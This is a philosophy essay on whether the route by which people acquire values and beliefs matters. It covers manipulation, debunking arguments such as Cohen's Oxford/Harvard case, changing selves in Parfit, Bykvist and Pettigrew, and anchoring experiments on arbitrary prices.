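Mele has used similar cases to argue that a person's history affects her moral responsibility. Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, discusses Sally, an exceptionally kind and gentle woman whose values neuroscientists replace overnight with those of a murderer called Chuck. She kills someone, and at the end of the day they restore her old values. Mele thinks Chuck is responsible for his murder but Sally is not responsible for hers. The same reasoning applies to good values. Manipulation gives Paul the values of a devoted father, and he then borrows money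 to pay for his daughter's first year at college. Many people would give him less credit than a father who had developed the same values himself.

Other philosophers doubt that such cases show so much. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* defends a theory on which blame depends on the good or ill will behind an action, with no explicit condition about history. It argues that this theory can explain why manipulation might reduce Sally's blame, and that the intuition that she is entirely blameless is misleading. A reviewer of Mele's book *Manipulated Agents* sees a general problem with basing definitions on readers' intuitions.

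The intuition about Beth may also combine two separate objections, that the dean wronged her and that she lost values she had spent years working out. If lightning had changed her brain in exactly the same way, nobody would have wronged her, but she would have lost just as much. Anyone who thinks Beth's new values would be her own in the lightning case is objecting to what the dean did. Neither objection shows that the life of a hard-working philosopher is a bad one. A colleague who uncovered the scheme a year later also couldn't simply hire the brainwashers to reverse it, because the new Beth would resist as firmly as the old Beth would have.

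Some manipulation causes lasting damage. Metz, in *Unlearning Agency*, argues that cults can undermine or destroy a member's sense of self and competence as an agent. His main example is Heaven's Gate, where several men volunteered for castration in accordance with their beliefs. A psychologist might be able to detect such damage without knowing how it happened. In that case the route is useful evidence about the endpoint, but the damage is what makes the endpoint bad. The claim that the route matters in its own right depends on cases like Beth's, in which nothing seems wrong with her now.

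### Persuasion that would work for anything

Carlsmith discusses a simpler test, which is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince his audience of anything, his success in convincing them of a claim is no evidence for it. The test also counts against the dean's brainwashers, who could presumably have given Beth a passion for golf.

But as Carlsmith points out, love of one's home town or family fails this test too. A woman who grew up in Leeds and loves it would probably have loved Lisbon if she had grown up there. If the climber's friends had been a choir, they could have won the climber over to singing just as easily. Carlsmith adds that people often distrust this kind of influence because it does not reliably lead to the truth. That reason does not apply if there is no independent truth about which town to love.

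The test also misses some troubling kinds of persuasion. Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists works because of its content, and the same book couldn't be used to make people generous. A sect might attract lonely people by promising that they will never be alone again, but that promise wouldn't help persuade them of something unrelated. So content-independence is a good reason for suspicion when the message is a factual claim, but a poor general test of whether someone's values are their own.

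### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford thought it mattered a great deal whether a statement was analytic (true just because of what its words mean, like "All bachelors are unmarried") or synthetic (true for some more substantial reason). At Harvard, Willard Van Orman Quine rejected the distinction.

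In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) recalls that he carefully studied Quine's arguments against the analytic/synthetic distinction and decided that they were bad. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and Cohen could not believe that this was a coincidence. He concluded that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, because going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

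Cohen allowed that his belief might have grounds. He imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already has answers to the other's arguments, but they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Good evidence and careful thought might explain what their beliefs have in common, but only upbringing explains the difference. Finding a Jewish triplet would raise the same problem for their shared Christianity, and finding an atheist quadruplet would raise it for their belief in God.

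Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument, because it appeals to the origin of a belief to cast doubt on it. Cohen's runs roughly as follows:

1. It is irrational to hold a belief instead of a rival one if you know that you have no good reason to favour it.
2. You have no good reason to favour it unless you can justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief.
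3. Many people can see that they hold a belief they grew up with because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who grew up with a rival belief.
4. So these beliefs are irrational.

Cohen was not sure the argument was sound. He found the premises hard to fault, but few people would call a thoughtful Catholic irrational merely for remaining one. He considered the reply that each community knows the deeper arguments for its own view. Oxford may well have offered a better case for the distinction than Harvard did, but Cohen could be fairly sure that Harvard offered an equally deep case against it. This gave him no reason to prefer the case he happened to know.

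The third premise does not cover every belief that people learn as children. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round would have believed it was flat if her parents had taught her that, but she can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. A blog post, *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), makes a similar distinction. If Cohen thinks that, considered impartially, the Harvard philosophers' reasons are as weighty as his own, this should immediately undermine his belief. The difficult question is whether he should think their reasons are equally weighty.

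### When an accidental cause matters

Explaining what caused a belief does not by itself criticise it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example in which he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps to cause his belief and also gives him a reason for it. White also doubts that a belief's irrelevant causes add anything to more familiar worries. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White thinks that Cohen's real problem is disagreement. On this account, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people reject the distinction, or would reject it if they studied at Harvard.

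Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief even if nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, their agreement would not be reassuring. She thinks that disagreement and irrelevant causes can both be evidence of error, and that a cause matters only when it gives people reason to think they are mistaken.

Her main example is an imaginary experiment on subliminal cues. Participants watch a video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards, the experimenters reveal that half of the videos contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't say who was in which group.

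Some invented numbers show how much a participant's confidence should fall. Suppose that she began by thinking it as likely as not that pet therapy works, and that people who read the data without cues reach the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time. The data convince her, so she is 90 per cent confident. She then learns that there was a 50 per cent chance that she saw cues that would have convinced her whatever the data showed. If the therapy works, the chance that she would be convinced is

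0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

If it does not work, the chance is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

Her confidence should therefore fall to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or about 63 per cent. It should fall to 72 per cent if the chance of having seen cues were 30 per cent, and to 57 per cent if the chance were 70 per cent. If she knew she had seen the cues, it should return to 50 per cent, because she would have been convinced in any case.

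She might reply that the therapy does work, so she must have been lucky enough to avoid the cues. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that people could respond to the accidents of their upbringing in much this way. Vavova objects that this reply assumes the belief that is in doubt. She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not depend on the belief or on their arguments for it.

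Vavova thinks Cohen should become less confident, given how he describes his own situation. Setting aside the dispute over the distinction, he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. But their students reached opposite conclusions about it, so something must have misled one group, and he has no independent reason to think it was the Harvard students. He would have one if Quine had been extremely charismatic and A. J. Ayer, a leading Oxford philosopher, had been boring, because he could then reasonably suspect that the Harvard students were more likely to have been won over by their teacher's charisma.

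The size of the influence also matters. At Sciences Po, the introductory groups had only a modest effect on students' politics. A student who heard this would have some reason to re-examine her opinions, but much less than Cohen had.

### Beliefs and tastes

Vavova's conclusion about Cohen depends on there being a fact about whether the distinction is sound, in which case the Oxford and Harvard philosophers cannot both be right. A liking for climbing does not have to match any fact, so the climber and the chorister can both be right to enjoy what they enjoy. Learning that a colleague's health decided whether she became a climber or a chorister therefore gives the climber no reason to expect an error. If a taste depends on a belief, as Bowles's enjoyment of ice cream may, the belief is still worth checking. Cohen also found it easier to accept that the past shapes people's feelings than that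 it shapes their beliefs.

Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. The members of a divided jury, for example, could all be rational. Beliefs would still differ from tastes, because jurors who disagree about whether the defendant did it cannot both be right. Vavova adds that even if several standards of reasoning are acceptable, a person can fail to follow her own, and bias or wishful thinking may be evidence that she has failed.

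Some judgements are harder to classify. The political theorist Brian Barry gave Cohen the example of two people who see the same play and disagree about how good it is. They may agree about its strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, and Barry thought neither need be irrational. Cohen replied that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each believes his own judgement is better, but that it would be peculiar to persist if they agree that only their backgrounds explain the difference. Cohen's reply seems right if they are making claims about the play's quality, but not if they are only reporting how much they enjoyed it.

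Suppose the climber thinks inheritance is unjust and the chorister disagrees. Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, at least one of the women is wrong, so Cohen's worry applies to them as it does to the philosophers. He also applied it to his own politics. He grew up in a working-class communist family in Montreal, and admitted that his confidence in his egalitarianism would be shaken if he met a twin of his who had been raised in a politically moderate home and was relaxed about limited inequality.

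Anti-realists deny that such independent moral truths exist. Some think that a moral claim is true relative to the attitudes of the person who makes it, so both women could be right. On this view, an accidental cause is no evidence that either woman missed an independent truth. Each could still be mistaken by her own standards, for example if the climber's view depended on a false belief about how much people inherit, or on envy that she would disown. Others think that moral claims express attitudes, so the two women disagree, but neither has to be wrong about a fact.

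Even on these accounts, moral views affect other people more than most tastes do. The climber doesn't mind how the chorister spends her weekends, but may mind a great deal if the chorister's party changes the inheritance tax.

### Three ways to give up meat

Suppose three women aged forty all think eating meat is wrong and have no wish to do it. Ruth read an argument about animal suffering, looked for replies and found them weak. Priya grew up in a vegetarian family. A campaign group was secretly paying Clara's flatmate, who showed her accurate articles about slaughterhouses, hid articles that defended farming and was especially friendly when Clara cooked lentils. Software could steer someone in much the same way.

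| | Would she have resisted the process? | Could it have led her to the opposite view? | Is it a reason to expect error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (argument) | No | Only if a bad argument would also have convinced her | Not by itself |
| Priya (upbringing) | Hard to say | Yes | Yes, if other families seem equally reliable |
| Clara (covert steering) | Yes | Yes | Yes, until she reads what her flatmate hid |

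Ruth's route looks best, but being persuaded by an argument is not always a good route. If she tends to accept whatever she has read most recently, a clever defence of farming might have persuaded her just as easily. She would then be like the orator's audience, even though she thinks of herself as someone who follows reasons.

It is hard to say whether Priya would have resisted her upbringing, because at three she had few settled preferences to resist it with. If she thinks families who eat meat are as likely as her own to teach their children sound morals, Vavova's principle gives her a reason to be less confident. She does not need to defend her fondness for her mother's dal in the same way.

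Clara has a complaint against her flatmate that neither of the others has against anyone. She also has reason to doubt her belief, because a campaign that hid the opposing case would have looked the same to her even if that case had been stronger. But if she reads the articles her flatmate hid and still thinks it wrong to eat meat, her belief has new grounds and is about as secure as Ruth's. She would still have good reason to find another flatmate, but the campaign would no longer give her good reason to change her mind about eating meat.

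Beth cannot repair the effects of her dean's scheme so easily. The brainwashers removed the values that would have led her to object, so her approval after learning the truth would be weak evidence that she had not been misled about how to live. Clara could still criticise what had happened to her. Whether people keep that ability may be the most important difference between good and bad routes, and it makes the harm of covert influence a matter of degree. A flatmate who hides a few articles does less damage than a sect that teaches its members to distrust everyone outside it.

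### Standards that also have a history

When Clara checks her flatmate's articles, she uses standards of evidence that she learned at school. To judge whether her school taught her well, she has to use other standards, which she also acquired somewhere. No one can inspect the routes to all their beliefs and standards before relying on any of them. If people could trust only what they had already inspected in this way, they could trust nothing, including the view that the route is what counts.

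A similar problem arises if someone's values count as her own only when she has used earlier values to approve of how she acquired them, because a baby has no earlier values with which to approve of how she acquired her first ones. Mele's condition for moral responsibility avoids this problem because, as Cyr states it, it only requires that nobody manipulated the person into acting as she did. A child who simply grows into her first values can meet that condition.

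In 2025 Mele returned to the question of whether people must also have a certain kind of history to be responsible. An imaginary adult who came into existence fully formed a minute ago would have no such history. But nobody would have manipulated her either, so she would meet a condition that only rules out manipulation.

Vavova's answer for beliefs depends on the difference between possible and probable error. Suppose one friend tells another that they might both be brains in vats. This is a familiar sceptical possibility and gives the listener no new evidence. It would be more alarming if the speaker confessed to having tossed a coin the day before to decide whether to put the listener's brain in a vat. Vavova requires people to revise a belief only when they have evidence of error, as the listener does in the coin case. She agrees with White that requiring people to establish their own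 reliability independently would be too demanding, since nobody could do this for all their beliefs at once.

Some philosophers want to debunk a much larger group of beliefs. They argue that evolution gave human beings moral beliefs that helped them survive, whether or not those beliefs were true. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents these philosophers with a dilemma. On one side of it, people have no reason to worry about their moral beliefs at all. Her earlier reasoning suggests why. To check all their moral beliefs independently, people would have to set them all aside, and it is not clear how they could then tell whether evolution had led them towards the moral truth or away from it.

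This answer stops the regress, but it has an unwelcome consequence. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to assess it, so her principle does not require him to revise it. The same would be true of a girl who grew up in the sect if everything she believed, including her idea of what counts as evidence, rested on the leader's word. The more completely he had shaped her mind, the less reason the principle would give her to doubt him. Few real people are in quite this position, though. A girl raised in the sect can probably count without relying on the leader's word, so she may notice that the world did not end on the date he predicted.

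## Which self does the judging

The woman in the sect rates her life 9 out of 10. At twenty-five she would have rated this life 3, and if she had settled elsewhere she would rate it 4. People who agree about every fact can still disagree about whether her life has gone badly, because they judge it from different standpoints. Those who think different endpoints are harmless tend to use each person's own judgment after she has settled, while those who think the sect was a disaster often appeal to the woman she was before she joined, or to an idealized version of her.

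### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for listening to the earlier self in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Pettigrew (2018) retells his example in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about making decisions when one's values may change. Pyotr, a young nineteenth-century Russian count, will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He is a socialist and wants the land to go to the peasants who farm it, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals and fears that he will too. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He also makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later his father dies, and Pyotr, who is no longer a socialist, asks her to cancel it.

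Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, even though the person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one Anna made the promise to. He judges this by how closely two selves are connected by such things as memories, beliefs and values. On his view, the older Pyotr cannot release Anna, just as a son cannot release his father from a promise made to his mother.

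Pettigrew offers a similar case without a promise. Fernando can sign a binding agreement that would send 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should probably sign.

In both examples, though, the earlier self is the more generous one. Suppose instead that a young count despises peasants and makes Anna promise never to let him give them anything. At fifty, after living among them, he wants to give them the land. Few people would think Anna had to keep her promise. If she ought to refuse the first count and help the second, the reason probably has much more to do with what the land would do for the peasants than with which of the count's selves came first.

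The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew thinks a past self's preferences can deserve some weight, for example if she made sacrifices that benefit the present self. But if earlier preferences always overrode later ones, nobody could outgrow an opinion. A gay man who grew up ashamed of being gay would have to judge his life by the standards he held as a boy.

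### Being glad afterwards

The later self may seem a better judge, since she knows what the chosen life is like. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a common way of appealing to her. One evening Elizabeth Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could likewise reason that she should conceive now because she will love her child and be glad she had him. Harman thinks it is clear that the girl should wait.

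Harman denies that the girl's later gladness will be a mistake. A woman who had a child at fourteen may accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her son exists, because she loves him. At fourteen she did not yet love him, so she had no such reason to prefer having him.

Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that people should already prefer whatever they can reasonably expect to prefer later, provided that the later preference will be reasonable and they will not be worse informed or worse judges by then. A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs, because a belief is always supposed to be true, and the truth about a given question does not change. But what it is reasonable for someone to prefer changes as she comes to love different people.

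Harman makes the same argument about parents who could give their deaf baby an implant that would let him hear. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up glad of it, and so will they. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable but that they should still choose the implant. She assumes that being deaf makes a life worse, which Barnes would dispute. Even without that assumption, her argument adds a possibility to the debate about adaptive preferences. A contented deaf man may simply value the person he has become. If so, he need not have adapted to a misfortune, but his contentment does not show that deafness is as good for people as hearing.

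It doesn't help to ask which choice would make someone more glad, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does, even when the prudent choice is right. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and only just manages to look after them and keep her job. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary has another baby, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable, while if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was careful.

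The climber's approval of her life has a similar weakness. She is glad she went to the wall partly because she loves the friends she made there, and she would have loved other friends if she had gone to the choir. Like the judges in Mill's test who prefer whichever state they entered last, she would probably approve of either life, so her approval is weak evidence that hers is the better one.

Harman still thinks that being glad later is usually some evidence of a good choice. For example, she would be glad to have worked on her paper because working on it was better. This evidence no longer counts if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. After ten years, the last two probably apply to most people who have settled into a way of life.

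### Choices that nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change people in ways they cannot assess in advance. An experience can be transformative because it is the only way someone could learn what something is like, or because it changes what she values. Having a child may do both. If so, a woman deciding whether to become a mother cannot imagine how motherhood would feel, and even if she could, she would judge it by values that motherhood might replace.

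Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, doubts that parenthood is so hard to imagine. Even if it is, she argues, a woman can rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what parents tell her. Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist.

Pettigrew treats a person's future values as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose the newcomer learns that among people like her who took up climbing, 60 per cent came to rate their lives 9 and 40 per cent came to rate them 4. Her expected rating is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, and she can work this out without knowing what a life of climbing is like. Paul replies that there is something inauthentic about making such a personal decision from statistics about other people. That may be a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the estimate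 is wrong.

The change in values is harder to deal with. Even if the newcomer could forecast perfectly how she will rate her life in ten years, she would still have to decide whether to go by that rating or her present one. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related concern in 2019 about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. One way to test a nudge is to ask the person afterwards whether she approves of it. But as Pettigrew explains in a later paper, she may approve only because the nudge led her to an experience that changed her values. The same problem could arise with software that treats people's approval as a sign of success.

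### Letting each self judge its own life

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, held that whether someone has been prudent depends on his own concept of the good, and noted that people's values change constantly throughout life. Krister Bykvist has proposed a rule for comparing lives that would give a person different values. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who must choose between teaching at Oxford and becoming a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever she chooses.

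If she judged the lives in Oxford and Sweden by the preferences she will actually have, whichever life she chose would be the better one. She would therefore have to know which she was going to choose before she could work out which to choose.

Bykvist's solution is to compare how much she would favour the Oxford life while leading it with how much she would favour the Swedish life while leading it. Neither self's opinion of the other life counts. Bykvist calls this thinking "diagonally", because in a grid with a row for each possible self and a column for each life, each self's rating of its own life lies on the diagonal. Bykvist had already applied the same idea to what a person prudentially ought to do in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006).

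The rule can go against a preference that every possible self shares. In Pettigrew's example, a canteen offers two menus that each start with a pill. Pill A makes people love both lemon sorbet and dark chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more. Pill B makes them hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. The first menu is pill A and the sorbet, and the second is pill B and the ice cream. The ratings below are invented.

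| | Rating of sorbet | Rating of ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| After pill A | **8** | 9 |
| After pill B | −9 | **−8** |

A diner will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet whichever menu she picks. But the first menu is better, because she will love what she eats. The diagonal rule gives this result by comparing the figures in bold.

Bykvist uses cases with this pattern to show that two attractive principles are inconsistent. One is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. The first implies that the meal with sorbet is good for the diner and the meal with ice cream is not. The second implies that the meal with ice cream is better. Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up the second.

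His rule is less convincing for the woman in the sect. She would have rated her other life 9 while leading it, and she rates life in the sect 9, so the rule ignores her earlier rating of 3 and treats the two lives as equally good for her. Bykvist could reply that he considers only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and hers may not be. But then the rule counts against the sect only if some other test has first shown that her preferences are not her own. He also assumes, for simplicity, that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and sets aside conflicts between her earlier and later selves. His rule therefore compares the lives the newcomer might lead, but it doesn't settle how much weight she should give her present values.

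### Taking an average

Pettigrew's theory gives weight to every self. He spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short account of his theory, he describes treating himself as a collective of selves, much like a corporation. The present self decides for all of them.

The present self can use its own beliefs about what will happen, because all the selves want accurate beliefs and none can object if it makes the best use of the evidence. But the selves want different things from life, so the others could object if the present self considered only its own values. Pettigrew therefore proposes that a person should take a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value each outcome, and use it to choose the option with the highest expected value.

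Here is a simplified version with only two selves in each possible life, the present one and the one that the life will produce. Suppose the present self rates life A 7 and life B 4. The self that A produces would rate A 8, and the self that B produces would rate B 10. If the present self has weight w and the later self has weight 1 − w, the values of the two lives are

A: 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w

B: 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w.

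Life A has the higher value exactly when 8 − w > 10 − 6w, which simplifies to w > 0.4, where w is the present self's weight.

| Weight of present self | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |

With a weight of 0, the present self doesn't count, and the calculation gives the same answer as Bykvist's rule. With a weight of 1, only the present self counts.

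Both rules require comparisons between different selves' ratings. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which can be measured equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the self that B produces rates more generously, so that its 10 means the same as a 7 from the others, A wins whatever the weights are. Bykvist thinks such comparisons are common in ordinary life, as when people say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. These comparisons are reasonable when the difference is large, but it is much harder to see how anyone could tell one self's 8 from another self's 9.

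### Becoming easily pleased

A weighted average can reward people for lowering their standards. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection and illustrates it with someone who lives in an oppressive society. She can campaign to make it less oppressive or learn to value it as it is. Suppose her past, present and future selves have equal weight. All three would rate the improved society 4. Her past and present selves rate the existing society 2, but if she adapts to it, her future self will rate it 10. Adapting averages 14/3, or about 4.7, and campaigning averages 4, so under this rule she should adapt.

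Pettigrew finds this result intolerable. His objection resembles Elster's complaint about the fox, except that here the fox would set out to despise grapes because he had calculated that he should. Bykvist's rule has the same problem in a purer form, because it compares only the 10 with the 4.

People's values adapt to their circumstances. Pettigrew cites research indicating that police training changes recruits' values to fit the job. In his example, Aneri chooses between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. With one set of numbers, her past and present selves rate police work 2, but as a police officer she would rate it 18. If she chose conservation work, her past, present and future selves would all rate it 6. Police work is then the better choice if her future police self gets a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or one quarter.

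Pettigrew suggests that the weights need not be equal, and that a person may give more weight to selves whose values are close to her present ones, at least on matters relevant to the decision. In the two-self example, the present self rates B 6 points lower than the self B would produce does, but rates A only 1 point lower than the self A would produce does. If the later self has a weight of 0.7 in life A but only 0.6 in life B, A wins by 7.7 to 7.6. If both later selves had a weight of 0.7, B would win by 8.2 to 7.7.

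He thinks this also explains why Fernando should not give in if his future self cares even more strongly about keeping the money. More extreme values are further from Fernando's own, so they get less weight. But this explanation works only if the weight falls fast enough. If a later self rated life B at 100, even a weight of 0.1 would raise life B's value to 13.6.

Pettigrew finds hardly any rules of rationality for setting the weights, and the few constraints he accepts are closer to moral ones. He lists considerations a person may find useful, such as shared memories, shared values and past sacrifices, and leaves the rest to her. Two people in the same position could therefore rationally choose different lives. His theory clarifies what people disagree about when they disagree about the standpoint, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

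Giving more weight to similar selves also protects whatever values a person starts with. It helps the newcomer resist the sect, because the sect would make her very unlike her present self. If she had grown up despising foreigners, it would also help her resist losing that prejudice.

### Trying to learn a value

Some people want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking with his friends is a waste of time, but would like to care a little less about seriousness and more about fun. He could spend more time with his friend Gail, who seems to get the balance right. If Giang gives more weight to the selves most like his current self, he may give too little to the one he hopes to become.

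Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about changes of this kind. Someone who aspires to a value already has a dim sense that it is worth having, and works to understand it better. A student might take a music class because she suspects there is something in classical music she can't yet hear, while knowing that this reason is inadequate. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate better reasons the student hopes to have later. In Callard's view, the later self sets the standard, so the student regards her present boredom as a failure to appreciate the music rather than as evidence against the class.

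This gives the change a direction that drift lacks. The student is trying to learn something, so she can fail. She might discover that she has been listening for the wrong things, or that she has learned to impress people at concerts without enjoying the music. The newcomer who goes to choir practice for the company and finds ten years later that she loves Bach could not have failed in this way, because she was not trying to learn anything. Callard's account also makes Paul's problem less severe, because an aspirant doesn't have to assess a completely unfamiliar life in a single decision. She can learn a little about the value, then use that to decide whether to go on.

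Pyotr's change was almost the reverse of aspiration. He saw it coming and did what he could to stop it from having any effect. This is a better reason for Anna to distrust his later self than the fact that it came later.

But aspiration does not guarantee that there is anything to learn. A recruit to the sect may sincerely aspire to holiness and see her doubts as a failure to understand it, just as the student sees her boredom. Someone who thinks values are only preferences could also say that the student has a preference about what to prefer. Pettigrew considers such preferences but does not let them overrule all the others. The later self's special authority seems to depend on whether the value is real, which brings back the question of what makes one endpoint better than another.

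### The four cases again

The rules lead to different verdicts on the four cases introduced at the beginning. The table uses the same invented ratings and weights the present and later selves equally in the average.

| Case | Earlier self alone | Bykvist's rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Tie (6–6) | A (8–7) | A (7–6.5) |
| Mirrored | Tie (5–5) | Tie (9–9) | Tie (7–7) |
| Regretted | A (8–3) | A (9–3) | A (8.5–3) |
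| Endorsed but worse | A (8–3) | Tie (9–9) | A (8.5–6) |

All three agree about the gambler, who regrets her life. They disagree about the sect because they treat the newcomer's rating differently. The two later selves are equally satisfied, so the average favours A as long as the newcomer has the same positive weight in both lives.

When the tea drinker and the coffee drinker each think the two drinks are equally good, Bykvist's rule and the weighted average both favour becoming the tea drinker, because she rates everything a point higher. If she enjoys her life more, this may be correct, but the reason has little to do with tea. If she is only easier to please, a milder form of the Stoic objection applies.

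In the mirrored case, the newcomer has no preference between climbing and singing, and both rules produce a tie. On Harman's argument, she can't break the tie by noting that she will be glad she became a climber, since she would be equally glad to have become a chorister. On Callard's account, she would have a reason to choose the choir if she were already trying to learn to appreciate music. But she arrived in the city with no such aim and went where someone took her.

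A small improvement to either life would also break the tie. Suppose a new climbing wall raises the climber's rating of her own life from 9 to 9.5. Bykvist's rule and the weighted average would now both favour climbing, even though an improvement of this size did not settle the choice between law and music. Someone who thinks the two lives are on a par could reply that different selves' ratings are too imprecise for half a point to matter. This would protect the view that neither woman is worse off, but it would make the rules less useful, because the same imprecision could hide the difference between an 8 and a 10.

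## How lasting the differences are

A worse endpoint harms people less if they soon leave it, whichever self judges it. The gap between the climber and the chorister could close within a year, last for the rest of their lives or, if they pass their preferences on, continue after they die. It is hard to tell which by watching them, because two tastes can look equally steady until something disturbs them. The most useful evidence comes from people whose circumstances changed after they formed a preference, since researchers can then see how much of the preference remained.

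### Arbitrary prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether a meaningless number could influence how much people value things. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and Belgian chocolates. Students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those with below-median numbers, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

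The general level of the students' prices was arbitrary, but the prices made sense in relation to each other. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The researchers suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, and the first one she chooses becomes a precedent. Suppose she would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and happens to agree to $25. She must then offer more than $25 for a better one. Someone who saw only her later choices would think she had always known what wine was worth to her.

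Experience did not remove the effect. In a second experiment, 132 students heard an unpleasant high-pitched sound through headphones for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not close significantly over nine trials, in which students listened to the sound whenever a randomly drawn price was higher than the one they had named.

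A third experiment, with 90 students, used sounds ten times as long and took the first number from each student's social security number. Some students priced the sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. Their average prices were:

| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

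Students who heard the shortest sound first asked for higher prices for all three sounds. Both groups seem to have based their first price largely on the arbitrary number, regardless of which sound they heard first, and then adjusted their other prices up or down from there. This is path dependence in Page's strict sense, because everyone priced the same three sounds and only the order differed.

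Bidding against other people didn't correct the prices either. In a fourth experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other to be paid for listening to sounds. Groups that had first considered a payment of 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents for a 60-second sound, while groups that had first considered a dollar bid $2.11. Members' bids became more alike during the auction in seven of the eight groups, but the 10-cent and dollar groups stayed apart. A student in a dollar group could have seen the others' bids and concluded that her own was about right.

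In a fifth experiment, new numbers weakened the influence of the first one without cancelling it. One group of students considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, each for a different sound, and the other group considered the same amounts in reverse order. On the first sound, the group that started at 90 cents asked for 39 cents more than the other. On the third sound, it still asked for 18 cents more, even though it had just considered 10 cents and the other group had just considered 90.

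These experiments are better evidence about prices than about preferences. At the end of the third one, the students ranked the sound among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. The arbitrary number had no detectable effect on its rank. The students may have known how much they disliked the sound compared with other things, and been unsure only how to express that in dollars. The second experiment also took only 25 minutes, so it cannot show whether the effect would have lasted until the following week.

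Economists also disagree about how reliable the findings are. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) report that they failed to replicate them. They argue that a surprising first result is often a false positive, especially if the study was too small to have much chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real, and that a test for an effect that doesn't exist gives a positive result by chance 5 per cent of the time. If the studies are large enough to detect 80 per cent of real effects, 64 per cent of their positive results will be correct. If they can detect only 20 per cent, the figure falls to 31 per cent.

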